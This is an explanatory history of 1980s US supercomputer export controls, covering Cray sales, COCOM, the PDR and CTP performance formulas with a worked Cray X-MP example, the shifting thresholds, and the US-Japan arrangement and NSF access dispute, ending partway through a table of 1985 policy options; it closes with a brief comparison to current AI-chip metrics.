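# Supercomputer export safeguards in the 1980s and the disputes over Cray sales

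## Why did the United States restrict sales of supercomputers in the 1980s?

In the 1980s the United States controlled where American companies could sell supercomputers, the fastest scientific computers of the time, because they had military uses. A machine that forecast the weather could also help design a nuclear warhead, and the government did not want the Soviet Union, or later a number of countries with suspected nuclear programs, to have one. It refused some sales and allowed others only after the buyer signed a security safeguard plan, which listed the conditions the buyer accepted for an export license, such as guards, limits on who could use the computer and records of what it ran. Proposed sales to India, China, Israel and other countries set off long disputes, most of them over machines from Cray Research, the Minneapolis company that dominated the market. The supercomputer controls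 are an early precedent for the security conditions now attached to licenses for selling AI chips to the Gulf states.

### The machines and their makers

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Supercomputers* (1986), a background paper for Congress, used the word "supercomputer" for whatever class of computer was the most powerful at the time. A machine could therefore stop being a supercomputer without changing, which made it hard to write a legal definition. In the first half of the 1980s, the class consisted mainly of vector machines such as the Cray-1 and Control Data's Cyber 205. An ordinary processor computes one result from one pair of numbers with each instruction. Datapro's *Cray Research Supercomputers* (1986), a guide for computer buyers, explained that a vector processor applies a single instruction to a long series of numbers, with a start-up delay only for the first. This suits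 the simulation of physical events, where a program applies the same formula at thousands of points.

Cray Research and Control Data were the established American makers. Three Japanese companies, Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, entered the market in 1983. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Firm's Flux Could Push Japan Past U.S* (1987) printed a count by the research firm Dataquest of the machines that each had installed by the end of 1986:

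| Maker | Country | Supercomputers installed |
|---|---|---|
| Cray Research | United States | 148 |
| Control Data and its subsidiary ETA | United States | 41 |
| Fujitsu | Japan | 38 |
| Hitachi | Japan | 11 |
| NEC | Japan | 6 |

The newspaper gave the average price as $14 million and forecast that the whole industry would sell no more than 40 machines in 1987, so one contested order was a noticeable share of a year's business. Time's *Technology*, a feature from about 1988, reported prices from $5 million to $25 million and some 300 machines in use.

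In 1983 a panel of federal agencies found that the U.S. government had bought or leased more than half of the latest class of supercomputer, of which makers had then sold only about 70 (Federal Coordinating Council on Science, Engineering and Technology [FCCSET], *Recommended Government Actions to Retain U.S. Leadership in Supercomputers*, 1983). The panel also put Western Europe at 40 percent of the market. It wanted to keep export controls but asked for faster licensing so that American companies would not lose foreign customers.

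Supercomputers were rare in the mid-1980s. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of papers for a secret meeting of the agencies that dealt with transfers of strategic technology, reports 109 US-origin supercomputers worldwide, excluding those at the Defense Department. Of these, 44 were abroad and 65 were in the United States, where government installations had 29, private owners 30 and universities six. Most private owners kept their machines for their own use, but two of the 30 leased time to any customer.

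The machines were also hard to hide. The processor might be no bigger than a hot tub, according to Time, but it often needed industrial refrigeration and sometimes a full-size mainframe to feed it programs. Johnston (1998) judged in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that the controls worked until the mid to late 1980s because early machines were large, few in number, and unable to run for long without the vendor's support, which made it difficult to acquire or use one covertly.

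### What the government feared

The main concern was nuclear weapons design. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the American weapons laboratories, was the largest user of supercomputers in the FCCSET panel's survey, with thirteen Cray-1s and two Cyber 205s. Weapons designers used supercomputers to simulate the shock wave that compresses a warhead's core, the multiplication of neutrons in the chain reaction and, for a hydrogen bomb, the behavior of matter during fusion. After an underground test, they used the data to correct the program.

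People disagreed about how much supercomputers helped in developing nuclear weapons. *Designing the Third World Bomb* (1990), a Wisconsin Academy Review article opposing pending sales to Brazil, Israel and India, cited Energy Department estimates that designing the high-explosive part of a weapon took about 180 physical tests in 1955 and fewer than five by 1990. The department had also run the wartime Manhattan Project design on a Cray, which computed the correct yield in twenty minutes. In the 1940s, nobody could determine that yield without exploding the bomb. Supporters of the sales replied, correctly, that the first bombs had been built without supercomputers. The article conceded that a country could make a first bomb without one. Its objection was that supercomputers would help a country develop smaller, more efficient warheads and missiles to carry them.

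The need for test data also reduces the danger somewhat. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) pointed out that simulations of nuclear explosions depend on data and programs that come partly from real tests and that few countries have. The fall from 180 tests to five was presumably due partly to decades of American test data as well as to faster machines. On this view, a supercomputer would most help a country that had already exploded a device, by letting it manage with fewer tests, or none, and conceal its progress.

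The State Department's papers named other uses, including anti-submarine warfare, which involves picking faint signals out of ocean noise, and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program, which included directed-energy weapons such as lasers. A draft policy among the same papers added advanced aerodynamics and hydrodynamics, and described supercomputers as known targets of Soviet military researchers and intelligence services. The papers barely mentioned codebreaking, although the National Security Agency, which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications, was represented at the meeting. Articles in the agency's classified journal later described how heavily its codebreakers relied on Cray machines, and stated that the NSA had built the world's largest supercomputer complex devoted to a single mission at a single site.

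None of these uses required a computer built specially for the military. To forecast the weather, a program divides the atmosphere into a grid, applies the equations of fluid flow to every cell, and repeats the calculation for each short time step. To design a missile's nose cone, an engineer lays a grid around the shape and calculates the forces on the air at each point. Both jobs require enormous amounts of similar arithmetic, which vector machines do well. The FCCSET panel's inventory of federal machines shows the same models in military and civilian use. The National Center for Atmospheric Research ran two Cray-1s, the model that the weapons laboratories used. The Defense Department had a Cray-1 for simulating the effects of weapons and a Cyber 205 for forecasting weather, while the Commerce Department ran civilian forecasts and ocean research on two Cyber 205s.

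Officials could therefore learn very little about a buyer's intentions from the hardware or the order for it. Examining the programs helped more, but was not always enough. According to the Wisconsin Academy Review article, the computations for airflow around an airliner are basically the same as those for airflow around a missile, and civilian fusion energy research uses the same kinds of program as hydrogen bomb design.

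### Licenses, COCOM and the agencies

The United States controlled supercomputer exports under the Export Administration Act, which let the president restrict exports for reasons of national security or foreign policy. Many goods could leave the country under a general license, which required no application. A supercomputer needed a validated license, which covered one particular sale and was granted only after government review. The exporter applied to the Commerce Department, naming the organization that would run the computer (the end-user) and the work it would do (the end-use). Commerce then consulted other departments. In 1985 Congress cut the deadlines for review by a third overall and let exporters selling to allied countries assume approval if Commerce did not respond within 30 days, according to the Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, which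 argued that the new law was too weak. Supercomputers, however, had their own interagency working group, which Commerce headed.

Export controls by one country achieve little if its allies sell the same goods. The Western states and Japan therefore coordinated theirs through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which kept common lists of what members would not sell freely to communist countries. These "proscribed countries" were chiefly the Soviet bloc and, on easier terms, China. After the Cold War, Goodman, Levin and colleagues observed in *High-Performance Computing* that COCOM had assumed that Soviet agencies were actively trying to divert Western technology, and that it had relied very little on Soviet cooperation. India, Israel and Brazil were not proscribed, so COCOM's embargo did not bar sales to them. Those sales depended on the American licensing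 system and on an understanding with Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers.

The departments in that system had different priorities. Commerce represented exporters' interests, and State considered relations with the buyer's government. Defense worried about diversion to the Soviet Union. Energy knew the most about weapons design, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then a separate body, argued for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. All five belonged to the Subgroup on Nuclear Export Coordination, which considered sensitive nuclear-related applications. However, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office, found that some sensitive licenses had been approved without review by Energy or the rest of the subgroup.

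The departments' positions also changed over time. At the August 1985 meeting, which dealt with foreign scientists' access to supercomputers inside the United States, most agencies wanted to bar nationals of proscribed countries from using any government supercomputer. Energy's representatives were reluctant and thought the facts behind the restriction were poorly developed. Five years later, according to the Wisconsin Academy Review, Energy and Defense were helping the arms control agency resist sales to Brazil, Israel and India that officials at Commerce and State supported.

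### Refusing, selling, or selling with conditions

The United States refused applications to export supercomputers to the Soviet bloc and attached conditions to almost every export it approved. The controls it worked out in 1984 covered every destination except Japan and Canada. Even NATO allies accepted a security plan, if only to keep Soviet-bloc visitors away from the computer.

India and Israel were the difficult cases. Both had friendly or at least workable relations with Washington, good scientists and respectable civilian uses for a supercomputer, but both were also doing nuclear work that the United States did not want to assist. Refusing a sale would offend the buyer's government and cost an American company millions of dollars. It might also lead the customer to buy from a Japanese supplier or build its own computer. If Washington approved the sale without conditions, it would have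 no say over the machine once it left the country. A sale with conditions seemed to avoid both problems. It also suited the technology, because a buyer that relied on the maker's engineers to keep the computer running would have them on site anyway.

The safeguards relied on deterrence. The State Department's 1985 papers recorded apparent agreement among the agencies that nationals of proscribed countries were unlikely to run military or intelligence work on an American supercomputer if they had reason to think they would be monitored, but might take the risk otherwise. Scientists from those countries had already received hundreds of hours on supercomputers in the United States, which some officials thought more than enough for work of military value. According to the same papers, supervised access would also mean more bureaucracy, an unwelcome burden on the managers of computer centers,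 and a greater chance of misuse than under a plain ban.

Safeguards depend on a monitor who can recognize forbidden work. A monitor can do this at a weather bureau that runs one forecasting program on one kind of data, since anything else would stand out in an audit. A university that opens its machine to the whole faculty is much harder to supervise, and according to the Wisconsin Academy Review article, effective inspection there was impossible.

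### From the Soviet bloc to nuclear proliferation

According to the 1985 papers, the restrictions were meant to stop proscribed countries from acquiring a supercomputer, and to stop their nationals from learning how to make one or using a Western machine for military or intelligence work. The Soviet Union was the main concern, but preventing the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries was probably also part of the policy, even though the papers don't list it as a goal. The Wisconsin Academy Review article credits the Reagan administration with keeping supercomputers from countries that were trying to get nuclear weapons.

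Around 1990, the main concern shifted from the Soviet Union to states such as Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea. In August 1990, Commerce licensed Control Data to ship six mainframes, worth $32 million, for safety analysis of Soviet civilian reactors. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990) reported that the company called them the most powerful computers the West had ever sent there. Senator John Glenn, a leading supporter of tight controls, had warned in 1989 that a country could acquire a nuclear arsenal without ever exploding a device. In 1990 the Bush administration launched the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. Johnston describes how it required exporters to apply for a license whenever Commerce gave notice that a product might be intended for use in making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles.

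By then, the Commerce Department's regulations contained five tests of a buyer country's record on proliferation: membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspection of all its nuclear activities, a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, its public statements and policies on proliferation, and its general cooperation on the issue. According to the Wisconsin Academy Review article, Brazil, Israel and India failed all five.

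The conditions became harder to enforce when their aim shifted from keeping out Soviet agents or visiting scientists to preventing buyers from using the computers for their own weapons programs. A buyer could help keep outsiders away, and locks, passwords and nationality checks were largely effective against them. Those measures were less useful when the people to be restrained might be the institution's own staff, who were allowed in the building.

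## How did the rules decide which computers were supercomputers?

For most of the 1980s, the American export rules contained no published definition of a supercomputer. According to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study of the controls (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), the United States and Japan instead kept a list naming the ten or so fastest computers. A new model came under the same controls if it exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second (100 megaflops), a measure of speed at the arithmetic most scientific programs depend on. The Commerce Department applied the definition informally, sale by sale, and manufacturers came to regard its decisions as arbitrary.

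The published rules for computers in general used an older measure, the processing data rate (PDR), as one of several criteria for deciding which machines an exporter could sell and to whom. PDR's defects explain much of the design of the measure that replaced it.

### The processing data rate

PDR estimated how many bits a processor handled per second, usually in millions (Mbit/s). It counted the bits in the instructions as well as the bits in the numbers. Hong Kong's *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* (1988), which used the same definitions as the American rules, set out the formulas in full. For fixed-point arithmetic, which in practice mostly means whole numbers, the rate was:

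(0.85 × bits in an addition instruction + 0.15 × bits in a multiplication instruction + 0.55 × bits in an operand) ÷ (0.85 × time for an addition + 0.15 × time for a multiplication)

An operand is a number that an instruction acts on. Suppose a computer has 32-bit instructions and 16-bit operands, and takes one microsecond to add and two to multiply. The top line comes to 40.8 bits and the bottom line to 1.15 microseconds, so the rate is about 35 Mbit/s. The instructions account for nearly four fifths of the 40.8 bits.

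A second formula gave the floating-point rate, and the higher of the two rates was the processor's PDR. Even the floating-point formula weighted the time for a fixed-point addition at 0.85, leaving 0.09 for floating-point addition and 0.06 for floating-point multiplication. If all three operations took equally long, making floating-point arithmetic infinitely fast would raise this rate by only 18 percent. The formulas also used the shortest operand that the machine supported, with a minimum of 16 bits for fixed-point numbers and 30 for floating-point numbers. A computer therefore got no credit for the fast 64-bit arithmetic that Crays were designed to do.

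*Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (Lawrence, 1989), a National Institute of Standards and Technology report for the Commerce Department's licensing office, found that the definitions had evolved over 15 to 20 years and no longer gave meaningful results for some common designs. The definitions assumed one calculation per instruction. A vector instruction produces many results, so there is no obvious way to divide its bits among them. Lawrence also concluded that the definition of execution time made no sense for machines in which one control unit directs many arithmetic units, each with its own memory.

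Pipelining, in which a unit starts a new calculation before finishing the previous one, caused a related problem. The Defense Department had drafted a handbook of worked PDR examples to settle such questions. Lawrence reworked one of its pipelined examples, assuming the machine overlapped its operations as much as possible, and got an execution time 25 percent shorter. This would raise the same machine's calculated speed by a third.

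The treatment of parallel computers was worse. If several processors shared a main memory, the rules added the full PDR of the fastest to 75 percent of the PDR of each of the others. If the processors had separate memories, the rules rated each one individually, as though it were a computer by itself. The 1987 limits for China show the result. An exporter could get approval for a machine with a total PDR of up to 155 Mbit/s and 72 megabits of main memory, or up to 100 Mbit/s and 134.5 megabits. Lawrence compared two machines built from the same processor, rated at 88 Mbit/s:

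| Machine | Memory | PDR under the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 linked processors | 8 megabits each | 88 Mbit/s | Within the limits |
| 2 processors | 80 megabits, shared | 154 Mbit/s | Over the limits |

China could buy the first machine even though it had eight times as many processors as the second. The China note did not use the "cumulative" rate, which adds up the rates of all the processors in a sale and would have put the first machine at 1,408 Mbit/s. The Commerce Department later revised the note.

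### A proposal to test the machines instead

An alternative to calculating a computer's speed from a formula was to measure it with test programs. In April 1988 a committee of scientists from NASA, the national laboratories and the National Bureau of Standards met to choose tests that could replace the floating-point formula. Bailey, Brooks and colleagues (1988) recommended four in *Benchmarks to Supplant Export "FPDR" Calculations*. The first required the whole machine to solve a system of 1,000 linear equations by any method the manufacturer chose. The others measured vector arithmetic, one-at-a-time ("scalar") arithmetic, and logical operations on bits. Each test would have its own export limit, because a single average makes sense only if regulators know what programs the buyer will run.

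The committee proposed to rate a parallel computer by multiplying the speed of one processor by the number of processors. This assumed that the buyer's programs fitted the machine perfectly. In everyday use, processors wait for one another and for memory, so sixteen of them rarely do sixteen times the work of one. But the committee reasoned that a foreign buyer chooses a computer that suits its purpose, and that an export official usually doesn't know the buyer's programs. Two members were uncomfortable with this because programs that fit so well might be too rare to be a realistic guide.

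The government did not adopt the tests as its definition. In June 1990 COCOM chose another calculated figure, composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops).

### Composite theoretical performance

The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department's licensing office, explained the method in a technical note to *Computers* (1994), the rule that revised the supercomputer definition that February. The calculation starts from "computing elements", typically the arithmetic units inside a processor, and has three steps.

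The **effective calculating rate, R,** of a floating-point element is one divided by the time for an addition or a multiplication, whichever is faster. If the time is in microseconds, R is in millions of operations per second. For a fixed-point element, R is one divided by *three times* the time for an addition, so a whole-number addition counts for a third as much. Simple logical operations get the same reduction. For a pipelined element, R is the rate it reaches once the pipeline is full, a rule that settled the dispute over start-up time.

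**The word-length adjustment, L.** An operation on long numbers does more than an operation on short ones. The note therefore multiplies R by

L = 1/3 + (word length in bits ÷ 96)

which is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. The product, R × L, is the element's theoretical performance (TP). If the element works with several word lengths, the highest TP counts.

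**The weighted sum.** For a machine with several elements that can run at the same time, the calculation ranks them from fastest to slowest and adds them up:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + C₃TP₃ + … + CₙTPₙ

The fastest element counts in full, and the performance of each of the others is multiplied by a coefficient, C, which is 0.75 if the elements share memory. For elements with separate memories, C starts at 0.75 and falls to 0.60 from the 33rd element, 0.45 from the 65th and 0.30 from the 257th. In most cases, C also shrinks in proportion if an element's data channels carry less than 20 megabytes per second. With fast connections, a machine with 1,024 equal elements rates about 360 times as high as one element. This method closed the gap that had let the sixteen-processor machine through, although the note still excluded computers joined only by an ordinary network.

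### A worked example: the Cray X-MP

Cray's hardware manuals for the early X-MP, the successor to the Cray-1, list a clock period of 9.5 nanoseconds, or about 105 million cycles per second. On long vectors, each arithmetic unit could deliver one 64-bit result per cycle. Addition and multiplication had separate units, so a processor could produce two floating-point results per cycle, for a peak of about 210 megaflops. The next model, the Y-MP, kept this arrangement. Wikipedia's *History of supercomputing* lists it at 167 million cycles per second and 333 megaflops per processor, again two results per cycle.

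The technical note treats units that do different operations in the same cycle as separate elements. The X-MP's main vector units were three floating-point units (an adder, a multiplier and a unit for reciprocals, which Cray used in place of division), a whole-number adder and a logical unit. All worked on 64-bit numbers, so L is 1 for each. The time per result is 0.0095 microseconds, so R is 1 ÷ 0.0095 = 105.3 for each floating-point unit and 1 ÷ (3 × 0.0095) = 35.1 for the whole-number adder and the logical unit.

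| Unit | R | L | TP | Coefficient | Contribution (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point addition | 105.3 | 1 | 105.3 | 1 | 105.3 |
| Floating-point multiplication | 105.3 | 1 | 105.3 | 0.75 | 78.9 |
| Floating-point reciprocal | 105.3 | 1 | 105.3 | 0.75 | 78.9 |
| Whole-number addition | 35.1 | 1 | 35.1 | 0.75 | 26.3 |
| Logical operations | 35.1 | 1 | 35.1 | 0.75 | 26.3 |

The first processor's total is about 316 Mtops. A second processor shares the same memory, so all five of its units get the 0.75 coefficient. It adds about 289 Mtops, or 92 percent of the first one's rating, for a combined total of 605. Under PDR it would have added 75 percent.

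In this example, the X-MP's rating in Mtops is 50 percent higher than its peak in megaflops, because the calculation in the note also counts reciprocals, whole-number arithmetic and logic. The two units therefore differ, although Goodman and colleagues call them roughly equivalent.

Gordon Bell, a computer designer who was then chief scientist at Stardent Computer, attacked the new measure, CTP, while it was still a proposal. In *If you like pointless exercises* (1991), he called it "a bureaucrat's delight" and objected that no machine could deliver its CTP on a real program, because the figure had no physical meaning. He thought PDR at least came close to the advertised peak speed and that an engineer could check it by experiment. Bell overrated PDR, whose formula had little to do with 64-bit arithmetic, but he was right that nobody could run a program and observe 316 Mtops. He also complained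 that a machine doing fast logical operations on 16-bit data could get the same rating as one doing 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Under the 1994 formula this was possible, but the 16-bit machine would need to perform six times as many operations per second.

### How the threshold moved

In 1988 Congress required a published definition of a supercomputer, and in December the Commerce Department proposed a threshold of 160 megaflops, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1. In January 1990 it replaced this with three thresholds. *U.S. Supercomputer Makers Challenge Export Proposal* (Markoff, 1990) reported that exporters would need a license for any computer above 100 megaflops. Special security requirements would start at 150 megaflops for most countries and at 300 for 23 American allies. IBM objected that the 100-megaflops definition would classify most of its large commercial computers as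 supercomputers.

The American Electronics Association, an industry group, proposed a threshold that would rise automatically. The government would average the peak speeds of the two most powerful computers on the market. A sale to a Western industrial country would require a security plan if the machine's speed exceeded 25 percent of that average. For sales to other countries, or to those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the threshold would be 10 percent. This fits the everyday meaning of "supercomputer" better than a fixed number does, but it suits the purpose of the controls less well, because the amount of calculation needed to design a given warhead does not increase when Cray releases a faster machine.

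The final definition used a fixed number. After talks with Japan ended in June 1991, the White House announced that supercomputers were computers above 195 Mtops (Fitzwater (1991), in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*). Neither the statement nor the history by Goodman and colleagues links this level to a particular machine. It was probably not based on the Cray-1, which comes to about 240 Mtops if one counts its units in the same way as the X-MP's, at 80 million cycles per second. The new threshold was therefore low enough to include this mid-1970s design, although it freed a small Cray model, the XMS, from the supercomputer controls.

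Desktop machines soon reached the limit. In early 1993, President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics on his first trip to Silicon Valley since the election. An employee there challenged him to raise the limit because the company was building workstations that exceeded it.

The reform that followed set the new threshold at 1,500 Mtops. The United States wanted 2,000, but it shared a common definition with Japan and needed Japan's agreement, and the negotiators settled on the lower figure in December 1993. The rule that put this into effect in February 1994 stated that the United States "continues to seek" 2,000. Accounts of the reform often wrongly give 2,000 as the new threshold. *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993), in the trade newsletter HPC Select News, announced that figure as decided, and Johnston repeated it five years later.

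The difference was large enough to affect a sale. By the method used above, one Y-MP processor rates about 500 Mtops. A four-processor Y-MP rates about 1,875, so it was still a supercomputer under the 1,500 Mtops threshold but would not have been under a threshold of 2,000.

| Date | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1991 | Named machines, and new ones above 100 megaflops | Informal practice |
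| December 1988 | 160 megaflops | Proposed |
| January 1990 | 100, 150 and 300 megaflops | Proposed |
| June 1991 | 195 Mtops | Agreed with Japan |
| September 1993 | 2,000 Mtops | American goal |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops | In force |
| January 1996 | None | Commerce removed the term |

Computers below the supercomputer threshold could still be controlled. Under the 1994 rule, exporters could ship machines of up to 1,000 Mtops to many countries under a general license, but the limit was 500 Mtops for countries on a special list for nuclear proliferation. A machine above the limit for its destination but below the supercomputer threshold of 1,500 Mtops needed a validated license. Changing any of these thresholds could also lift the license conditions on computers already delivered.

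In January 1996 Commerce dropped the definition. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) deleted the word "supercomputer" and the section of the rules devoted to it, and sorted countries into four tiers with different CTP limits. Western Europe and Japan had no limit. Most of Latin America and countries such as South Korea and Poland could receive up to 10,000 Mtops without a validated license. For a third tier that included India, China and the Middle East, the limit was 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers or those suspected of weapons work. The fourth tier contained the countries the State Department listed as supporters of terrorism. Officials no longer had to decide whether a computer was a supercomputer, and the same machine could be freely exportable to one country and strictly controlled for another.

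### What a peak speed leaves out

CTP, like PDR, rates the arithmetic a computer could do without delays. In practice, arithmetic units often wait for data. The formula does not measure memory speed, so two computers with the same CTP can perform very differently if one has faster memory. It accounts only partly for the connections between processors, through the coefficients. Slow connections reduce the rating, but this reduction does not apply to the first dozen elements if those elements are fast enough.

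Software matters at least as much. Bailey and colleagues thought the buyer's choice of algorithm was probably the largest influence on performance. They also noted that up to 30 percent of supercomputing at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, could be scalar work, which vector units do little to speed up. If a program spends 30 percent of its time on scalar work, faster vector units can make it run at most about three times as fast.

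The government eventually accepted much of this criticism. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the renamed licensing office, replaced CTP in 2006, it acknowledged that the formula arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers relative to large collections of ordinary processors. The formula also overstated the scientific speed of cheap microprocessors, by as much as a factor of two, because it counted the short-word operations they use for sound and video. These errors worked against the aim of the controls, since the vector machines had greater military value and the microprocessors were on sale everywhere.

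The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. It multiplies the peak speed by 0.9 for a vector processor and by 0.3 for any other kind, roughly reflecting how the two performed in real applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security had also considered formulas that included the speed of memory or of the connections between processors, but found that they were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. Adjusted peak performance is still based on peak speed, which has considerable advantages for a legal threshold. Anyone with the maker's specifications can work it out before the sale, and a manufacturer cannot lower it by running a test badly.

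Since no measure of hardware could show what the buyer would do with the machine, the threshold only decided which sales needed special scrutiny.

### The measure for AI chips

Current U.S. rules rate AI chips by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the control on advanced chips partly to simplify the calculations, and the new formula is much shorter than CTP. TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, counting a multiplication and the addition that goes with it as two operations. If the chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second therefore has a TPP of 16,000. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimeters, so this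 chip would score 20 if that area were 800 square millimeters. The density measure is meant to cover small, efficient chips that individually fall below the TPP limit but that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Both measures share CTP's main weakness, because they count peak arithmetic and leave out the speed of the memory and of the links between chips, which often determine how fast an AI model runs.

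## What did the United States and Japan agree about supercomputer exports?

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to require foreign buyers of their supercomputers to keep nationals of the proscribed countries from using the machines. American negotiators also promised Japan a matching rule for computers inside the United States, which led to a dispute with American universities. The two governments revised the arrangement in 1991, when nuclear proliferation had become the main concern, and disagreed over its threshold until late 1995.

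### The decision to approach Japan

On March 16, 1984, the Senior Interagency Group on the Transfer of Strategic Technology, a committee of the American agencies concerned with sensitive exports, decided to seek an agreement with Japan. The State Department's papers for the committee's August 1985 meeting explain why. The United States already refused to ship supercomputers to the Soviet bloc, but Soviet scientists could travel to countries that had them. Withholding the machines seemed futile if these visitors could study them there, or even run military programs on them. Washington could put a condition about visitors into the license for an American computer, but it had no such control over the computers that Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC had begun to sell the year before.

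Japan agreed to make its foreign supercomputer sales conditional on "no access for COCOM proscribed nationals", as the United States did with its own. The clause barred people by nationality, regardless of their work. A Polish astronomer visiting a Western European university, for example, could not use its new Cray to model a star. Basing the rule on nationality made it easy to apply, because a computer center can check a passport much more easily than a program. The clause also covered Chinese nationals, but the Reagan administration was relaxing other restrictions on China, and officials expected to reconsider that point.

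The papers do not date the agreement, but Goodman and colleagues place it in 1984, so the two governments must have reached it between the March decision and the end of that year. Its legal form is less certain. American officials called it an agreement or a "regime", and Goodman and colleagues call it an arrangement. It was almost certainly not a treaty, which would have needed the Senate's consent and could hardly have been kept secret. Each government carried it out through its own export licensing, and Johnston describes Japan's system as similar to the informal American one. The United States did not publish final regulations on the subject until 1992.

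By August 1985 the arrangement included West Germany. The papers mention a regime "in place with Japan and the FRG" (Federal Republic of Germany) and a partnership with both countries, but they do not explain West Germany's role. West Germany was not a competing supplier but had bought supercomputers, so its role was presumably to keep proscribed nationals away from the machines on its territory.

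A footnote in the papers instructed readers to treat the existence of the regime as classified. Part of it became public within weeks. *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*, a September 1985 news report in Physics Today, mentioned bilateral agreements with West Germany and Britain. Officials still spoke guardedly. In December, Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers* quoted Pamela Smith, a State Department aide, who suggested that an effective policy might also need to cover "supercomputers made by our allies". A Pam Smith is on the list of participants at the August meeting, which the chairman had opened by reviewing the international regime already in place.

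### Why two suppliers needed a common rule

When two countries sell similar machines, their security conditions become part of the competition. A buyer choosing between a Cray and a Fujitsu compares speed and price, but also how many guards it must pay for, which of its scientists it must exclude, and whether foreigners will inspect its programs. Even if both governments prefer strict conditions on every sale, each can help its own manufacturer win an order by asking for less. The other government can then match the weaker terms or lose the sale, and in either case the buyer gets a supercomputer under weaker safeguards.

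A common rule removes this incentive only if each government can tell whether the other is following it. India's attempt to buy a supercomputer showed how difficult it was to tell. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (December 1986) reported that India had become interested in a Japanese model during a long deadlock with Washington over safeguards. In November, the United States and Japan agreed on ground rules for competing for the order. By the end of December, Washington was complaining that the Japanese were not complying.

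The newspaper gave no details of the alleged breach, and American officials had an American bid to protect. But the episode suggests that the original clause was too narrow. It specified which foreigners could not use a computer, but not the other conditions a buyer had to accept, which India and the United States were arguing about. The ground rules were probably the 1986 modification of the agreement, which McLoughlin and Fergusson list but do not describe.

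According to Johnston, American manufacturers complained more broadly that Japan enforced the guidelines less strictly, which let its companies sell in markets closed to Americans. Johnston does not name any such sale. Goodman and colleagues attribute part of the resentment to secrecy, because the two governments did not publish the terms and manufacturers came to suspect that their Japanese rivals faced easier ones. *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*, a 1995 opinion article in Yomiuri Shimbun, said that Japan's controls were as strict as America's. The article argued for keeping the controls, while the manufacturers wanted to loosen them, so neither side was neutral.

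Japan was strict about visitors. At the August 1985 meeting, William Schneider, the under secretary of state who chaired the committee, reported that Japan had been "particularly vigorous" and had already refused three dozen visa applications to keep proscribed nationals away from supercomputers. This is consistent with the complaints about sales, because refusing visas cost Japan's computer makers nothing, while insisting on strict conditions in India could have lost one of them an order worth about $15 million.

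### The promise of a rule at home

The United States had no such rule for its own supercomputers. When this came up in the talks with Japan, the American negotiators replied that the matter was under review and that they planned to act soon. They also said Washington intended to create a single security package with domestic and international parts. More than a year later, Japan was turning away visitors, but the United States still had no domestic policy.

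In May 1985, the committee discussed a draft that would have barred nonresident citizens of proscribed countries from using any supercomputer that the U.S. government owned or controlled. Computer centers would have had to issue passwords to all users except those barred, avoid direct links to networks in the proscribed countries, and monitor how people used the machines. Officials thought it sensible to start with the government's own computers, but someone pointed out that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, was about to pay for supercomputers at universities.

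The NSF had announced early that year that it would spend $200 million on supercomputer centers at Cornell, Princeton, the University of Illinois and the University of California at San Diego. The centers were meant to give thousands of academics access to machines for unclassified basic research, which few had been able to use before. But the NSF's proposed contracts with the universities barred nationals of the Soviet bloc and China. Physics Today reported that the NSF had added this clause on its own initiative, knowing that a national policy was on the way. NSF officials told the New York Times that the Defense Department had suggested the wording (Sanger, 1985, *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers*).

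Cornell, Princeton and Illinois refused to sign. Only San Diego accepted the restriction, and its contract had been negotiated by the private company that was to run the center. The NSF then proposed that the centers promise to follow whatever national policy the government adopted. San Diego and Princeton agreed, although Princeton reserved the right to withdraw if the policy infringed academic freedom. Illinois and Cornell also objected to the new wording, and the NSF dropped it for them. Its general counsel, Charles Herz, said the agency would have to enforce a policy signed by the president in any case.

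### The options of August 1985

The committee met on August 12 to choose a policy. Schneider told its members that if the United States wanted to preserve the safeguards in the international regime, it needed a domestic system that was their "functional equivalent". For universities and private owners, the working group had prepared three options:

| Policy | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|
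| No access, enforced through visas | It matched Japan's practice and the condition on exports, and would affect few people | It would end some joint research and might provoke new limits on American scientists working in the proscribed countries |
| No access, with exceptions approved by the government | It allowed for cases that mattered to the universities | Officials would have to review each case, and foreign buyers might demand the same flexibility |
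| Indirect access, with computer centers screening and monitoring the work | Harmless research could continue, and the screeners would learn what the programs contained | Centers would have to supervise remote access, and Washington could no longer insist on a full ban abroad |

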